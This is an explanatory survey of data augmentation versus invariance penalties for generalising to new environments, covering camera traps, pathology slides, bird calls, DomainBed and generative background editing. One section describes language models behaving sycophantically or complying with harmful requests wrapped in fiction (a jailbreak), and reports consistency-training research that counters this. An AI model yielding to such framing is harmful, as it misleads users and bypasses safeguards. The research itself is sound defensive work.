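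The remaining dataset, BirdCalls, contains 4,897 five-second recordings from 12 microphones in the northeastern United States, Hawaii and the southwestern Amazon. The model must recognise 31 species, or the absence of any bird, in recordings from three microphones absent from training. The sound of local insects helps identify the species because it reveals the region, but microphone settings don't help. The augmentation therefore pastes a bird's call onto a birdless recording from the same region, then varies the brightness and colour of the spectrogram, a picture of the sound, to imitate different microphone settings.

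The table gives results in new environments, as macro F1 for iWildCam and BirdCalls and accuracy for Camelyon17. LISA blends examples of the same class from different environments.

| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2% | 27.8 |
| Mixup | 28.9 | 69.4% | 26.3 |
| LISA | 29.6 | 73.6% | 29.4 |
| IRM | 27.8 | 62.4% | 28.3 |
| CORAL | 30.3 | 62.3% | 27.7 |
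| DANN or a variant | 28.6 | 64.5% | 27.0 |
| Best generic method | 33.3 | 75.3% | 31.8 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5% | 37.8 |

The best generic method was RandAugment on both image datasets and random filtering of high or low frequencies on BirdCalls. Each method had the same budget of ten tuning runs. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) had reported 82.0% on Camelyon17 with random augmentation, so the size of targeted augmentation's advantage depends on the baseline, but its 90.5% is well above that figure too. On iWildCam, targeted augmentation also gave effective robustness, meaning that it improved performance at new cameras by more than scores at familiar cameras would predict. Generic methods improved it only by about the predicted amount.

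The gains were smaller for CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions. When Gao and colleagues added targeted augmentation to its fine-tuning, its score at new cameras rose from 43.5 to 45.5, and its accuracy on slides from the new hospital rose from 96.0% to 97.1%. Accuracy on the slides had little room to improve, but augmentation still removed more than a quarter of the errors. Pretraining on varied data therefore provided much, but not all, of the benefit that augmentation gave the smaller networks.

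### Randomising the habitat as well

Gao and colleagues tested whether preserving habitat matters by removing the restriction on backgrounds, pasting animals onto empty photographs from any camera and bird calls onto recordings from any region.

| Training | iWildCam | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Restricted background | 36.5 | 37.8 |

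Randomising habitat lowered performance by 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls. This supports the advice to keep useful environment features, but most of the improvement over ordinary training came from changing the background, whether or not habitat was kept. Unrestricted pasting still beat the best generic method on both datasets. The linear model with unlimited data does not predict this, although the simulations with little data and few environments showed a similar pattern.

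The test also understates the harm of removing habitat completely. On both datasets, training altered each example with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, so the model could still learn the link between animals and their habitats from the unaltered photographs.

To restrict backgrounds, the program only checked which species each camera had recorded. This is a simple proxy for habitat, as no one labelled the cameras as savanna or forest. When the researchers instead restricted backgrounds to the same country, using approximate coordinates, the score was 36.7, almost the same as the 36.5 from the species check. The proxy probably works less well for rare animals. If only one training camera has recorded a species, the program can paste that species only onto other photographs from the same camera, so the link between the species and that camera's trees remains.

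### Why colour changes can help or harm

Wiles and colleagues found that colour jitter harmed performance on Camelyon17 but was essential on two datasets of simple objects, where the task was to name an object's shape whatever its colour. They also tested the operations in RandAugment one at a time, using environments absent from training. The colour operation improved results on most of their datasets but worsened them on Camelyon17.

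Their explanation is that an augmentation helps when it imitates a way the data really vary. Object colour was what differed between training and test in the two shape datasets. The colours of a slide also vary, but in a more restricted way, because they come mainly from two dyes: haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns much of the surrounding tissue pink. The amount of each dye that the tissue takes up varies between hospitals. Ordinary colour jitter can produce colours that no combination of the dyes would, and it can reduce the contrast between nuclei and their surroundings, which a model needs to recognise a tumour.

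Stain colour jitter works on the dyes instead:

1. It takes the negative logarithm of each pixel's colour values. Light passing through two layers of dye is reduced by multiplication, so the logarithm turns the combined effect into a sum.
2. It uses a fixed matrix of dye colours to convert these values into an amount of each stain, S.
3. It replaces S with αS + β, where α is a random number close to 1 and β a random number close to 0.
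4. It converts the new amounts back into an image.

Gao and colleagues drew α, which multiplies the amount of dye, from within 5% or 10% of 1. If a dye lets through 50% of light of some colour, 10% more of it lets through about 47%. The slide looks slightly darker, as if another laboratory had prepared it, but the cells keep their shapes. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) describes the same operation as randomising each image's average stain level while leaving the other information available for prediction.

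The two findings therefore concern different alterations, and both fit the rule of matching real variation. They do not show that every ordinary colour change is harmful on slides, because the damage depends on which colours change and by how much. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, RandAugment raised accuracy on Camelyon17 by about ten points even though it includes colour operations. In *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (2026), basic colour jitter was too weak rather than harmful, giving too little variety to bridge severe staining differences in another collection of slides.

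Researchers working on pathology slides now commonly adapt the augmentation operations to the subject. *MorphGen* (2025) describes earlier work that adapted RandAugment by adding changes relevant to pathology and removing unrealistic ones. The manual and automated versions both performed competitively, which suggests that the list of operations can matter as much as the method of choosing among them.

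### Harm to particular classes

An alteration can preserve the label for most classes but remove the evidence for the label in a few. Random resized cropping, a standard part of training on ImageNet, cuts out a random part of a photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. This should change only noise features, such as the object's position and size, but the crop may leave out the object.

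*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compared networks trained with random crops and with a fixed central crop. On average, random cropping lowered accuracy in 12.3% of ImageNet classes. The class "cassette player" lost 22.0 percentage points and "maillot", a type of swimsuit, lost 21.2. These losses don't show in average accuracy because most classes improve. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) found that on three datasets of small images, average accuracy rose at first as crops became more severe, then fell as accuracy on some classes dropped sharply.

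Part of the reported harm comes from the labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label, although many pictures show several objects or fit two class names. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with corrected labels that accept every plausible answer, comparing each class's accuracy under the strongest cropping with its best accuracy at any strength. With the corrected labels, the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. Accuracy for "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels because the network had changed which of two acceptable names it preferred. Under the corrected labels, the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy for that class.

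The remaining losses have a different cause. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but is still labelled "car". The network then learns to call wheels "car", so accuracy falls on the class "wheel". An earlier attempt to fix such losses withheld strong augmentation from the classes that lost accuracy, and it failed. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the harmful examples come from the other class, in this case "car", so a developer must crop cars less severely to protect "wheel". They weakened the augmentation for classes that the network increasingly predicted by mistake, and improved accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

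These experiments show that whether a feature is noise can depend on the class. The size of an object in the frame is irrelevant for telling a car from a dog, but it helps to tell a photograph of a car from one of a wheel. The experiments used ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they do not measure harm in new environments.

*The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) describes the general trade-off mathematically. It defines the diameter of a set of alterations as the largest change the set can make to an input. A small diameter keeps the altered data close to the originals but does little to prevent memorisation. A large diameter makes the model depend less on individual training examples but moves the training data further from the real data. The paper's bounds favour a moderate diameter on average, though the best diameter could still differ between classes.

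### What could replace expert knowledge

Targeted augmentation requires a developer to know which environment features are useful and to have a tool that changes only the others. The three examples above relied on animal outlines, the colours of the dyes, and boxes marking each call in time and frequency. A developer working with a new kind of data may have no equivalent.

Learning from several environments how they differ can partly replace knowing this in advance. *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (2021) did this for staining at different hospitals. The learned augmentation beat ordinary colour changes at every unseen hospital in its tests, and performance varied less between hospitals. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (2026) keeps the physical description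 of the stain and uses data from several centres to set how far it may vary. Training then concentrates on the hardest variations within that range. The range no longer has to be guessed, but someone must still know that the stain is the feature to change.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, propose a procedure that needs no description of the subject. It uses the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, its strength, and a phase, its position. The phases retain much of an image's structure, while the amplitudes carry more of its overall style. For an image x₁ and an image x₂ from another environment, the procedure is:

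1. Blend the amplitudes in a chosen region of frequencies: A_mix = (1 − λ)A(x₁) + λA(x₂).
2. Combine the result with the phases of x₁ and convert it back into an image, x_f.
3. Blend the original pixels separately: x_p = (1 − λ₁)x₁ + λ₁x₂.
4. Blend the two results: x̂ = (1 − λ₂)x_f + λ₂x_p.

The label stays that of x₁. The pixel blend restores detail that the frequency blend can blur, but it may also damage useful features. An experiment measured each part, including on Galaxy10, where the model classifies the shapes of galaxies photographed by different telescopes:

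| Blending | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls | Galaxy10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 91.4% | 30.1 | 49.5% |
| Pixels only | 29.1 | 69.8% | 32.4 | 50.5% |
| Frequencies only | 34.2 | 95.3% | 35.1 | 58.5% |
| Both | 36.3 | 96.3% | 38.3 | 62.3% |

The iWildCam and BirdCalls scores are close to the 36.5 and 37.8 that Gao and colleagues achieved with hand-designed augmentations. On Camelyon17, the method scores 96.3%, compared with 90.5% for Gao and colleagues and 91.4% for the same training without blending. But the method has the advantage of training on unlabelled images from the target environments, which Gao and colleagues did not use. It therefore replaces expert knowledge with a sample of the conditions in which the model will work, and a developer preparing for unknown hospitals has no such sample. The blending ratios also need tuning.

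A follow-up, *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), chooses which frequencies to blend by calculating how strongly the network's training loss responds to a small change in each amplitude. It takes more from the target image where the response is stronger. This improved on other general-purpose methods by 2.1 to 9.3 points on the same four datasets. But a strong response shows only that the network uses a frequency, not that the frequency is spurious. It may help to identify the animal.

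Gao and colleagues suggest inferring the useful environment features from the training environments. This should be easier for features that many environments share. Dozens of cameras may be in savanna, so a developer can check whether savanna predicts the same species at all of them, but a particular pair of trees appears at only one camera and can't be checked this way. A developer can also test whether a feature is useful by training one model with it preserved and another with it randomised, then comparing their scores at cameras held out from training. This comparison is practical with 243 cameras, but it can easily mislead with three training hospitals, because a feature that happens to help at one held-out hospital may be useless at the next.

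## Augmentation and invariance penalties compared

A developer with data from several hospitals or cameras can design an augmentation for the data or add an invariance penalty to the loss. Published scores for the two approaches are hard to compare because the studies often differ in other ways.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires the same amount of tuning for every method. A penalty has a weight to tune, an augmentation has a strength, and both share settings such as the learning rate with ERM. A researcher who tries 100 combinations of settings for a new method and one for ERM will probably find that the new method performs better, even if the two are equally good.

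The rule for choosing the final model must also be the same. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compare three rules:

- **Training-environment validation:** set aside a fifth of the data from each training environment, and choose the model that is most accurate on all of it together.
- **Leave-one-environment-out validation:** hold out each training environment in turn, choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out ones, and retrain on all of them.
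- **Test-environment validation:** choose the model that is most accurate on a sample from the test environment.

Developers normally lack such a sample, so the third rule only indicates what better selection could achieve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

It is harder to give augmentation and invariance penalties equal knowledge. On Camelyon17, Gao and colleagues' targeted augmentation scored far higher than IRM, but it relied on their knowledge of how hospitals stain tissue, while IRM used only a record of which hospital each slide came from. A cleaner test gives both methods the same altered images and changes only the loss.

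### Penalties on top of generic augmentation

DomainBed, a benchmark built by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, applies the same tuning and model selection procedures to every method. It covers 14 methods and seven image datasets, including PACS, Coloured MNIST and the camera-trap photographs of Terra Incognita. For each method and each held-out environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they ran the whole study three times. In total, they trained 58,000 models.

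On the five datasets not derived from MNIST, every method trained with the same augmentation, ERM included. It consisted of random crops, horizontal flips, random colour changes and a 10% chance of conversion to greyscale. For these datasets, the benchmark therefore measures what a penalty adds to generic augmentation. The table gives accuracy in new environments, averaged over all seven datasets:

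| Method | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-environment-out | Test-environment validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point. CORAL is an exception in their results, leading by 1.8 points under leave-one-environment-out validation, but they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. The averages make IRM and V-REx look worse than they do on most datasets. With training-environment validation, both trail ERM by about seven points on DomainNet, which accounts for nearly all of their average shortfall.

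The augmentation raised ERM's average accuracy only slightly, from 66.0% to 66.6%. It added 4.6 points on Terra Incognita and 2.3 on PACS, but lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points on the other three datasets. The networks had already trained on augmented ImageNet photographs, so they had probably absorbed some of the benefit. DomainBed shows that neither this generic augmentation nor a penalty adds much, on average, to a carefully tuned, pretrained network, and is not evidence that augmentation works better than penalties.

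Coloured MNIST gives a different result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used no augmentation there, because anyone who knows how the dataset was made could solve it by recolouring the digits. These scores average over three tests, each with a different environment held out:

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 51.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 36.7% | 40.3% | 36.9% |
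| Test-environment validation | 57.8% | 67.7% | 67.0% |

The first and third rules chose from the same 20 models, so the search had produced IRM models that relied much less on colour, but validation on the training environments did not select them. IRM's advantage over ERM is ten points if the developer can use the test environment to choose a model, and half a point otherwise.

Stronger augmentation can remove the gains from specialised methods. In *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021) added style transfer to both the baseline and leading methods for generalising to new environments. The methods' original advantage over the baseline almost always disappeared. This fits the 2020 version of the DomainBed paper, in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that augmentation is a form of feature removal. If an augmentation has already stopped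 a model from using a feature, a penalty on that feature has no further effect.

### Comparisons from 2026

Newer penalties have not changed the result much. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, report 83.8% on PACS for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL and 85.5% for Fishr, which penalises differences between environments in the variance of the training gradients. Averaged over four DomainBed datasets, Fishr scored 1.0 point above ERM. CORAL, which had the highest average in the original study, scored 1.7 points below ERM. Switching from ResNet-50 to a small vision transformer made a larger difference than either penalty, raising ERM's average from 59.8% to 61.9%.

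Nguyen and colleagues also offer a reason why penalties can reduce accuracy. If a penalty requires each class to have the same distribution of features in every environment, each additional environment adds constraints. They prove that if the model meets them all exactly, adding environments cannot increase the information its features carry about the label. They tested this on rotated and coloured digits by dividing a fixed number of training images among more and more environments. With the largest number of environments, CORAL's accuracy was 69.4% at a penalty weight of 1 and 59.8% at a weight of 500.

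Their remedy is to match features only within groups of environments, which the network learns to form. On PACS, the same network scored 89.1% with no matching, 87.1% when it matched all environments and 89.0% when it matched within groups. Matching within groups therefore avoided the loss in accuracy but did not improve on no matching by itself. The network reached 90.9% only with further terms that controlled how it formed the groups.

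Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, kept a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed and trained only the layers on top of it. ERM and IRM both averaged 62.2% on PACS. Their method, which learns which of three kinds of invariance suits the data, reached 64.3%. However, they chose the penalty weight using accuracy in the test environment. When they trained the whole network and tested it on photographs, the advantage disappeared: their method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. On Coloured MNIST, their method scored 45.2%, ERM 27.2% and IRM 21.3%. All three scores are below chance, so even the best model relied partly on colour.

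Penalties did somewhat better in a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare nine methods, including ERM, with equal tuning and training-environment validation. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal, and no method was consistently best. But one method, which uses the same gradient reversal as DANN, had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and inputs that had several training environments, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. This is modest but fairly consistent evidence that a penalty can help.

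### Different methods for different shifts

Averaging results over datasets can hide the conditions in which a method works. Wiles and colleagues used more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets under spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data. Four of the datasets show simple objects that vary in properties such as colour and angle. The other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

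One method augmented the data using CycleGAN, which learns to translate images from one group into another without matched pairs. Given red shapes and blue shapes, for example, it can learn to repaint a red circle blue. This learned augmentation was consistently the best method under spurious correlation, but its gains were smaller under the other two shifts.

Pretraining on ImageNet did best under low-data drift. With unseen data, pretraining and the standard ImageNet augmentation were the most consistent. Penalties sometimes helped, especially DANN under low-data drift and unseen data, but they were rarely much better than simple augmentation. With smaller training sets, the generic augmentations did poorly, while pretraining and learned augmentation continued to help.

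The comparison between learned augmentation and penalties was fair in one important respect, because both used the recorded value of the attribute that shifted, such as colour. The rule for selecting models was less fair. In most tests, Wiles and her co-authors chose models by accuracy on data like the training data, and the Coloured MNIST results show how badly this can work for a penalty when there is a spurious correlation.

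The study is also limited because each dataset had only one label and one shifting attribute, whereas real photographs contain many attributes that shift together. The rankings also varied by dataset. With unseen data, augmentation or DANN did best on Camelyon17, while on iWildCam the choice of network mattered most. On one dataset of simple shapes, every method named the colours of unseen shapes perfectly, but not the shapes of objects in unseen colours. Wiles and her co-authors conclude that nobody can yet pick the best method from the dataset alone.

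They also tested augmentations without the penalties that normally accompany them. For instance, they left out AugMix's consistency penalty and the special training objective from earlier work that used CycleGAN for augmentation. Their results therefore provide little evidence about combining augmentation with penalties.

### Penalising the difference between an example and its copy

A penalty can also compare an example with its altered copy instead of comparing whole environments, as AugMix's consistency penalty does. Huang, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *DAIR*, use this loss for an example z and its copy z̃:

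½ℓ(z) + ½ℓ(z̃) + λ · (√ℓ(z) − √ℓ(z̃))²

The first two terms are the ordinary training losses on originals and copies. The third grows as the difference between those losses grows, and its square roots keep it on the same scale as the other terms. Suppose a model that uses colour has a loss of 0.04 on an original and 0.64 on its recoloured copy. Its average loss is 0.34 and its penalty is (0.2 − 0.8)², or 0.36. A model that uses shape might have a loss of 0.49 on both, so its average is 0.49 and its penalty is zero. Augmentation alone favours the colour model, which has the lower average loss. Adding the penalty with λ = 1 favours the shape model, because the colour model's total rises to 0.70 while the shape model's stays at 0.49.

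Huang and colleagues tested the loss on Coloured MNIST and rotated digits. "Augmentation alone" uses the same copies with λ = 0, and IRM treats the originals and the copies as two environments.

| Originals | Copies | Test images | ERM | Augmentation alone | DAIR | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with label 80% of the time | Colour agrees 90% | Colour agrees 10% | 32.70% | 40.91% | 72.58% | 68.06% |
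| Colour agrees 80% | Random colours | Colour agrees 10% | 32.70% | 29.61% | 73.10% | 63.13% |
| Upright | Any angle | Turned 90° | 18.82% | 95.82% | 95.95% | – |
| Turned 90° or 270° | Turned 22.5–67.5° or 202.5–247.5° | Upright or upside down | 17.71% | 71.05% | 84.08% | 42.33% |

Adding copies with random colours did not help without the penalty, even though random colours carry no information about the label. This is probably because the network could distinguish the copies from the originals. The originals are all red or green, and among them colour predicts the label better than shape (80% against 75%). A network can therefore use colour on red and green digits and shape on the others. The test digits are red or green, so the network uses colour on them and fails. The penalty rules out this strategy because it grows when the network responds differently to a red or green digit and its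 copy in another colour.

On rotated digits, the penalty adds only 0.13 points of accuracy when the augmented copies cover every angle, including those in the test, but 13 points when the copies and the test images share no angles. The larger gain is evidence against the strictest version of the view that augmentation only widens the training distribution, because adding the penalty improved accuracy outside the copies' range while the copies stayed the same.

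The Coloured MNIST scores probably depend on knowledge of the test conditions. Huang and colleagues chose λ by validation accuracy, which was only 47.9% with λ = 1 in the first experiment. On images coloured like the training data, a network that relied on colour would score at least 80% and one that relied on shape about 75%, so the validation images must have resembled the test images. Validation accuracy ranged from 48% to 73% across the values of λ they tried, so a poor choice would have lost most of the gain.

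### Invariance as a constraint

Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, turn the penalty into a strict requirement. They assume that a function G produces all the variation between environments. If x is an underlying image, G(x, e) is the same image as it would look in environment e. They also assume that this change never affects the label. The aim is a model f that does well in the worst environment:

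minimise over f the maximum over e of E[ℓ(f(G(X, e)), Y)]

This is hard to solve directly because most environments are absent from the training data. But if f gives the same answer in every environment, its loss is the same in all of them and the maximum drops out. The problem becomes:

minimise E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], subject to f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every environment e and almost every x

Nobody can write down G for differences between hospitals, so Robey and his co-authors train an image-to-image network on the training environments to approximate it. Their algorithm then alternates between improving the model and adjusting the weight on the constraint, instead of keeping that weight fixed.

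They report gains of up to 30 points over earlier methods on benchmarks that include Coloured MNIST, Camelyon17 and PACS. In an ablation on Coloured MNIST, training on the transformed images as ordinary augmentation scored more than 20 points below training with the constraint, although both used the same learned transformation. Robey (2024) specifies in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a thesis that includes this work, that they chose settings for Coloured MNIST by holding out environments one at a time. The result is therefore stronger evidence for a penalty on pairs than the DAIR experiments, which appear to have used validation data similar to the test data.

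Robey and his co-authors point out that Coloured MNIST violates their second assumption, because the label influences the colour. Their theory therefore does not explain the success on that dataset. In practice, the learned G is also limited to the kinds of variation that appear among the training environments. If the constraint covers staining but the new hospital's scanner also blurs the slides, the loss does not discourage the model from relying on sharp edges.

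### Mixing examples across environments

LISA, from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), uses environment labels as IRM does but has no penalty. Like mixup, it blends pairs of training images and their labels, but it chooses each pair in one of two ways:

- **Same label, different environments.** A waterbird on water and a waterbird on land give a waterbird on a mixed background. The label stays the same while the background changes.
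- **Same environment, different labels.** A waterbird and a landbird, both on water, give a mixed bird on water. The background stays the same while the label changes, so the background cannot account for the change.

For each blend, the algorithm picks one of the two at random, with a probability that the developer tunes by cross-validation. The first works better when there are many environments or the spurious correlation is not very strong. The second works better when environment and label are strongly correlated.

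LISA doesn't require a developer to name the spurious feature, but it can only combine examples that are in the training data. If every waterbird in the training set is on water, LISA has no pair of waterbirds with different backgrounds to combine. LISA did worse than targeted augmentation on all three datasets that Gao and colleagues tested.

### Consistency training in language models

Language models also use shortcuts. A model may answer a factual question correctly, then give a wrong answer if the user says they prefer that answer, which is called sycophancy. It may refuse a harmful request but comply when the user puts the same request inside a piece of fiction, which is one form of jailbreak. In both cases, extra text that should not affect the model's response changes it.

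Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two remedies at Google DeepMind. Both start from pairs of prompts, a clean one and a "wrapped" one with the misleading text added. The first remedy, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), records the model's answer y to the clean prompt before training, then trains the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. As *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) sets out, the loss for one wrapped prompt is:

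−log π_θ(y | wrapped prompt)

Here π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. This is data augmentation in which the model supplies its own labels.

The second remedy, activation consistency training (ACT), ignores the answer and matches the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each word or word fragment:

average over positions t and layers l of ‖h_θ(wrapped) − h_initial(clean)‖²

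Like CORAL and DANN, ACT acts on internal features, but it compares two versions of the same prompt instead of two collections of examples. Irpan and colleagues found training unstable when they matched every position, so they matched only the text that both prompts end with.

Before training anything, they checked whether matching activations could reduce sycophancy. They ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on prompts wrapped in misleading text and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The share of answers that avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%. Overwriting a single layer raised it only to 65%, so the misleading text influenced the answer through many layers.

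They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, searching over learning rates for every method. BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally, and neither lowered accuracy on ordinary questions. BCT reduced jailbreaks more. ACT matches activations over the end of the prompt, so it gives less protection when a jailbreak adds its text there, although it still helped then.

The source of the target answers also mattered. Training on wrapped prompts with answers from an older, weaker model gave worse results than BCT on nearly every measure. A developer who reuses such a dataset to train a newer model may therefore teach it the older model's weaknesses.

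The comparison is fair in that BCT and ACT used the same pairs of prompts, and so had the same information about the misleading cue. It does not support the idea that penalising internal features must work better because it acts more directly on the model's computation. Both methods also depend on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. If the clean answer is wrong, BCT trains the model to repeat the error. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites work by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

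### When a penalty adds something to good augmentation

The case for a penalty is strongest when unaltered originals stay in the training set and the model can distinguish them from the copies. In this situation, penalising differences within pairs added 20 to 40 points on Coloured MNIST. A penalty offers much less when the augmentation replaces every original and covers the test conditions. On Waterbirds without minority groups, for example, background swapping did well with no penalty, while CORAL did worse than ERM.

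A penalty on pairs may also help when the copies come close to the test conditions but do not include them. There is less evidence for this, and it comes mainly from one experiment with rotated digits.

Penalties that compare whole environments, such as IRM and CORAL, have a weaker record. In principle they could deal with spurious features that no augmentation alters. On most image benchmarks, however, they have improved on ERM with generic augmentation by about a point at best, and results on Coloured MNIST suggest that much of the difficulty lies in choosing the penalty weight. A developer who can set aside data from an environment with a different spurious correlation has a better chance of choosing a good weight. Without such data, time spent improving the augmentation is likely to help more than time spent on a penalty.

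A penalty also makes mistakes in the augmentation more harmful. In ordinary augmentation, a 6 rotated until it looks like a 9 is one confusing example among many, but a strong penalty requires the model to treat it like the upright 6. When Huang and colleagues rotated digits by any angle, validation accuracy was 96.2% with a penalty weight of λ = 1 and 72.8% with λ = 100. They did not test why accuracy fell, but the drop is a reason to check the altered copies before raising the weight.

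## Can generative models supply environments the data lack?

Background swapping can use only backgrounds that someone has photographed, and a programmed operation such as stain jitter makes only the changes its author planned. An image generator has neither limit. Given the prompt "a fox in deep snow", it can produce snow even if every photograph in the classifier's training set shows grass. Whether such images help the classifier on photographs of real snow depends on where the generator learned what snow looks like.

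### What a generator can know about a new environment

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, state the aim of this kind of augmentation formally. A developer has real data S_base from one distribution and wants a model that works on another distribution, Q. A generator built from some source S_aug produces synthetic examples S̃. The augmentation succeeds if

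L_Q(train(S_base, S̃)) < L_Q(train(S_base))

where L_Q is the trained model's error on Q.

If the developer trains the generator on S_base alone, every synthetic image is a function of S_base and random numbers, so it can't contain information about Q that S_base lacks. For example, a generator trained on slides from three hospitals gets no information about how a fourth stains its tissue. The generator may also copy the biases of its training data. If most waterbirds in the training images are on water, most of the waterbirds it generates may be too.

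Such a generator can still smooth the boundary between classes, but Kulynych and colleagues cite studies in which this worked about as well as repeating rare examples, or only modestly better. The generator can also recombine what the data contain. The learned augmentation that Wiles and colleagues tested did this, and it helped most when the training set already included every colour.

A generator trained on external data can add information that the original dataset lacks. In the medical case that Kulynych and colleagues examine, Ktena and colleagues trained a diffusion model on external image collections, including unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier would be used. They used the model to generate images of particular diagnoses in under-represented demographic groups. Classifiers trained on both real and generated images performed more consistently across groups and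 generalised better to new clinical sites.

Developers need labelled images from Q to confirm such a gain, but they often turn to generation because they have too few of them. A few hundred may be enough for testing but too few for training. A developer with none can measure accuracy only on data like S_base, and that accuracy may rise while accuracy on Q falls.

### The assumption that replaces the missing photographs

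Let p(x | y, e) be the distribution of real images of class y in environment e, and p_G(x | y, e) the distribution of images the generator produces when prompted for y in e. A developer who has no photographs from e and trains on generated images instead assumes that the two distributions match in every feature the classifier might use. This is a stronger assumption than that the images look real to people, because a generated airliner may look convincing even with its engines in the wrong place.

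The developer must also be able to name e in a prompt, which is easy for snow but hard for the blur of an unfamiliar hospital's scanner. In their review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that widening the training distribution with synthetic data does not guarantee that it covers the conditions of use.

Editing a real photograph requires a weaker assumption than generating a whole image, because it keeps the photographed object and generates only its surroundings.

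### How a diffusion model changes a background

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise ε to an image, and a network ε_θ estimates that noise from the noisy image z_t, the noise level t and a caption c. Training minimises

E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

The program generates an image by starting from pure noise and repeatedly removing the noise that the network estimates, with a prompt in place of the caption. It edits a background by regenerating only the pixels outside the object.

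Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, use this procedure:

1. A detector that accepts text finds the object, such as a bird, and a second network traces its outline. The program skips images in which the detector finds nothing.
2. A diffusion model fills in everything outside the outline, once for each of four prompts. For Waterbirds the prompts describe an ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountain and a forest floor.
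3. The program pastes the original object back, with a slightly shrunken and blurred edge.
4. The detector checks the result, and the program discards any image in which it no longer finds the object.

Each bird therefore appears on two new water and two new land backgrounds. If the originals stay in the training set, the share of images whose background matches the bird falls from 95% to 59%.

Yadav and colleagues first train a network to give similar features to different versions of the same object. For a version with features z and another version with features z⁺, the loss is

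−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₙ exp(sim(z, zₙ)/τ) ]

Here sim measures similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the other images in the batch. The loss is low when the two versions resemble each other more than they resemble other images. The researchers then train the classifier with group DRO, which requires a label for each image's background. The prompt provides this label for generated images.

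The table gives worst-group accuracy. In MetaShift, cats and dogs appear with different furniture and objects in training and on shelves at test. The NICO++ task is to tell foxes from wolves, and the test images show autumn and dimly lit scenes. DaC recombines parts of training images and uses no generator.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
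| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| DFR | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| DaC | 92.4% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Yadav and colleagues | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The prompts mentioned no shelves, autumn scenes or dim light, so the large gains over ERM on MetaShift and NICO++ did not come from imitating the test backgrounds. It is less clear that the generator was necessary. On Waterbirds and NICO++, the method beat the best method without a generator by 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. On MetaShift the difference was 3.4 points, with a standard deviation of about 2 points for each method.

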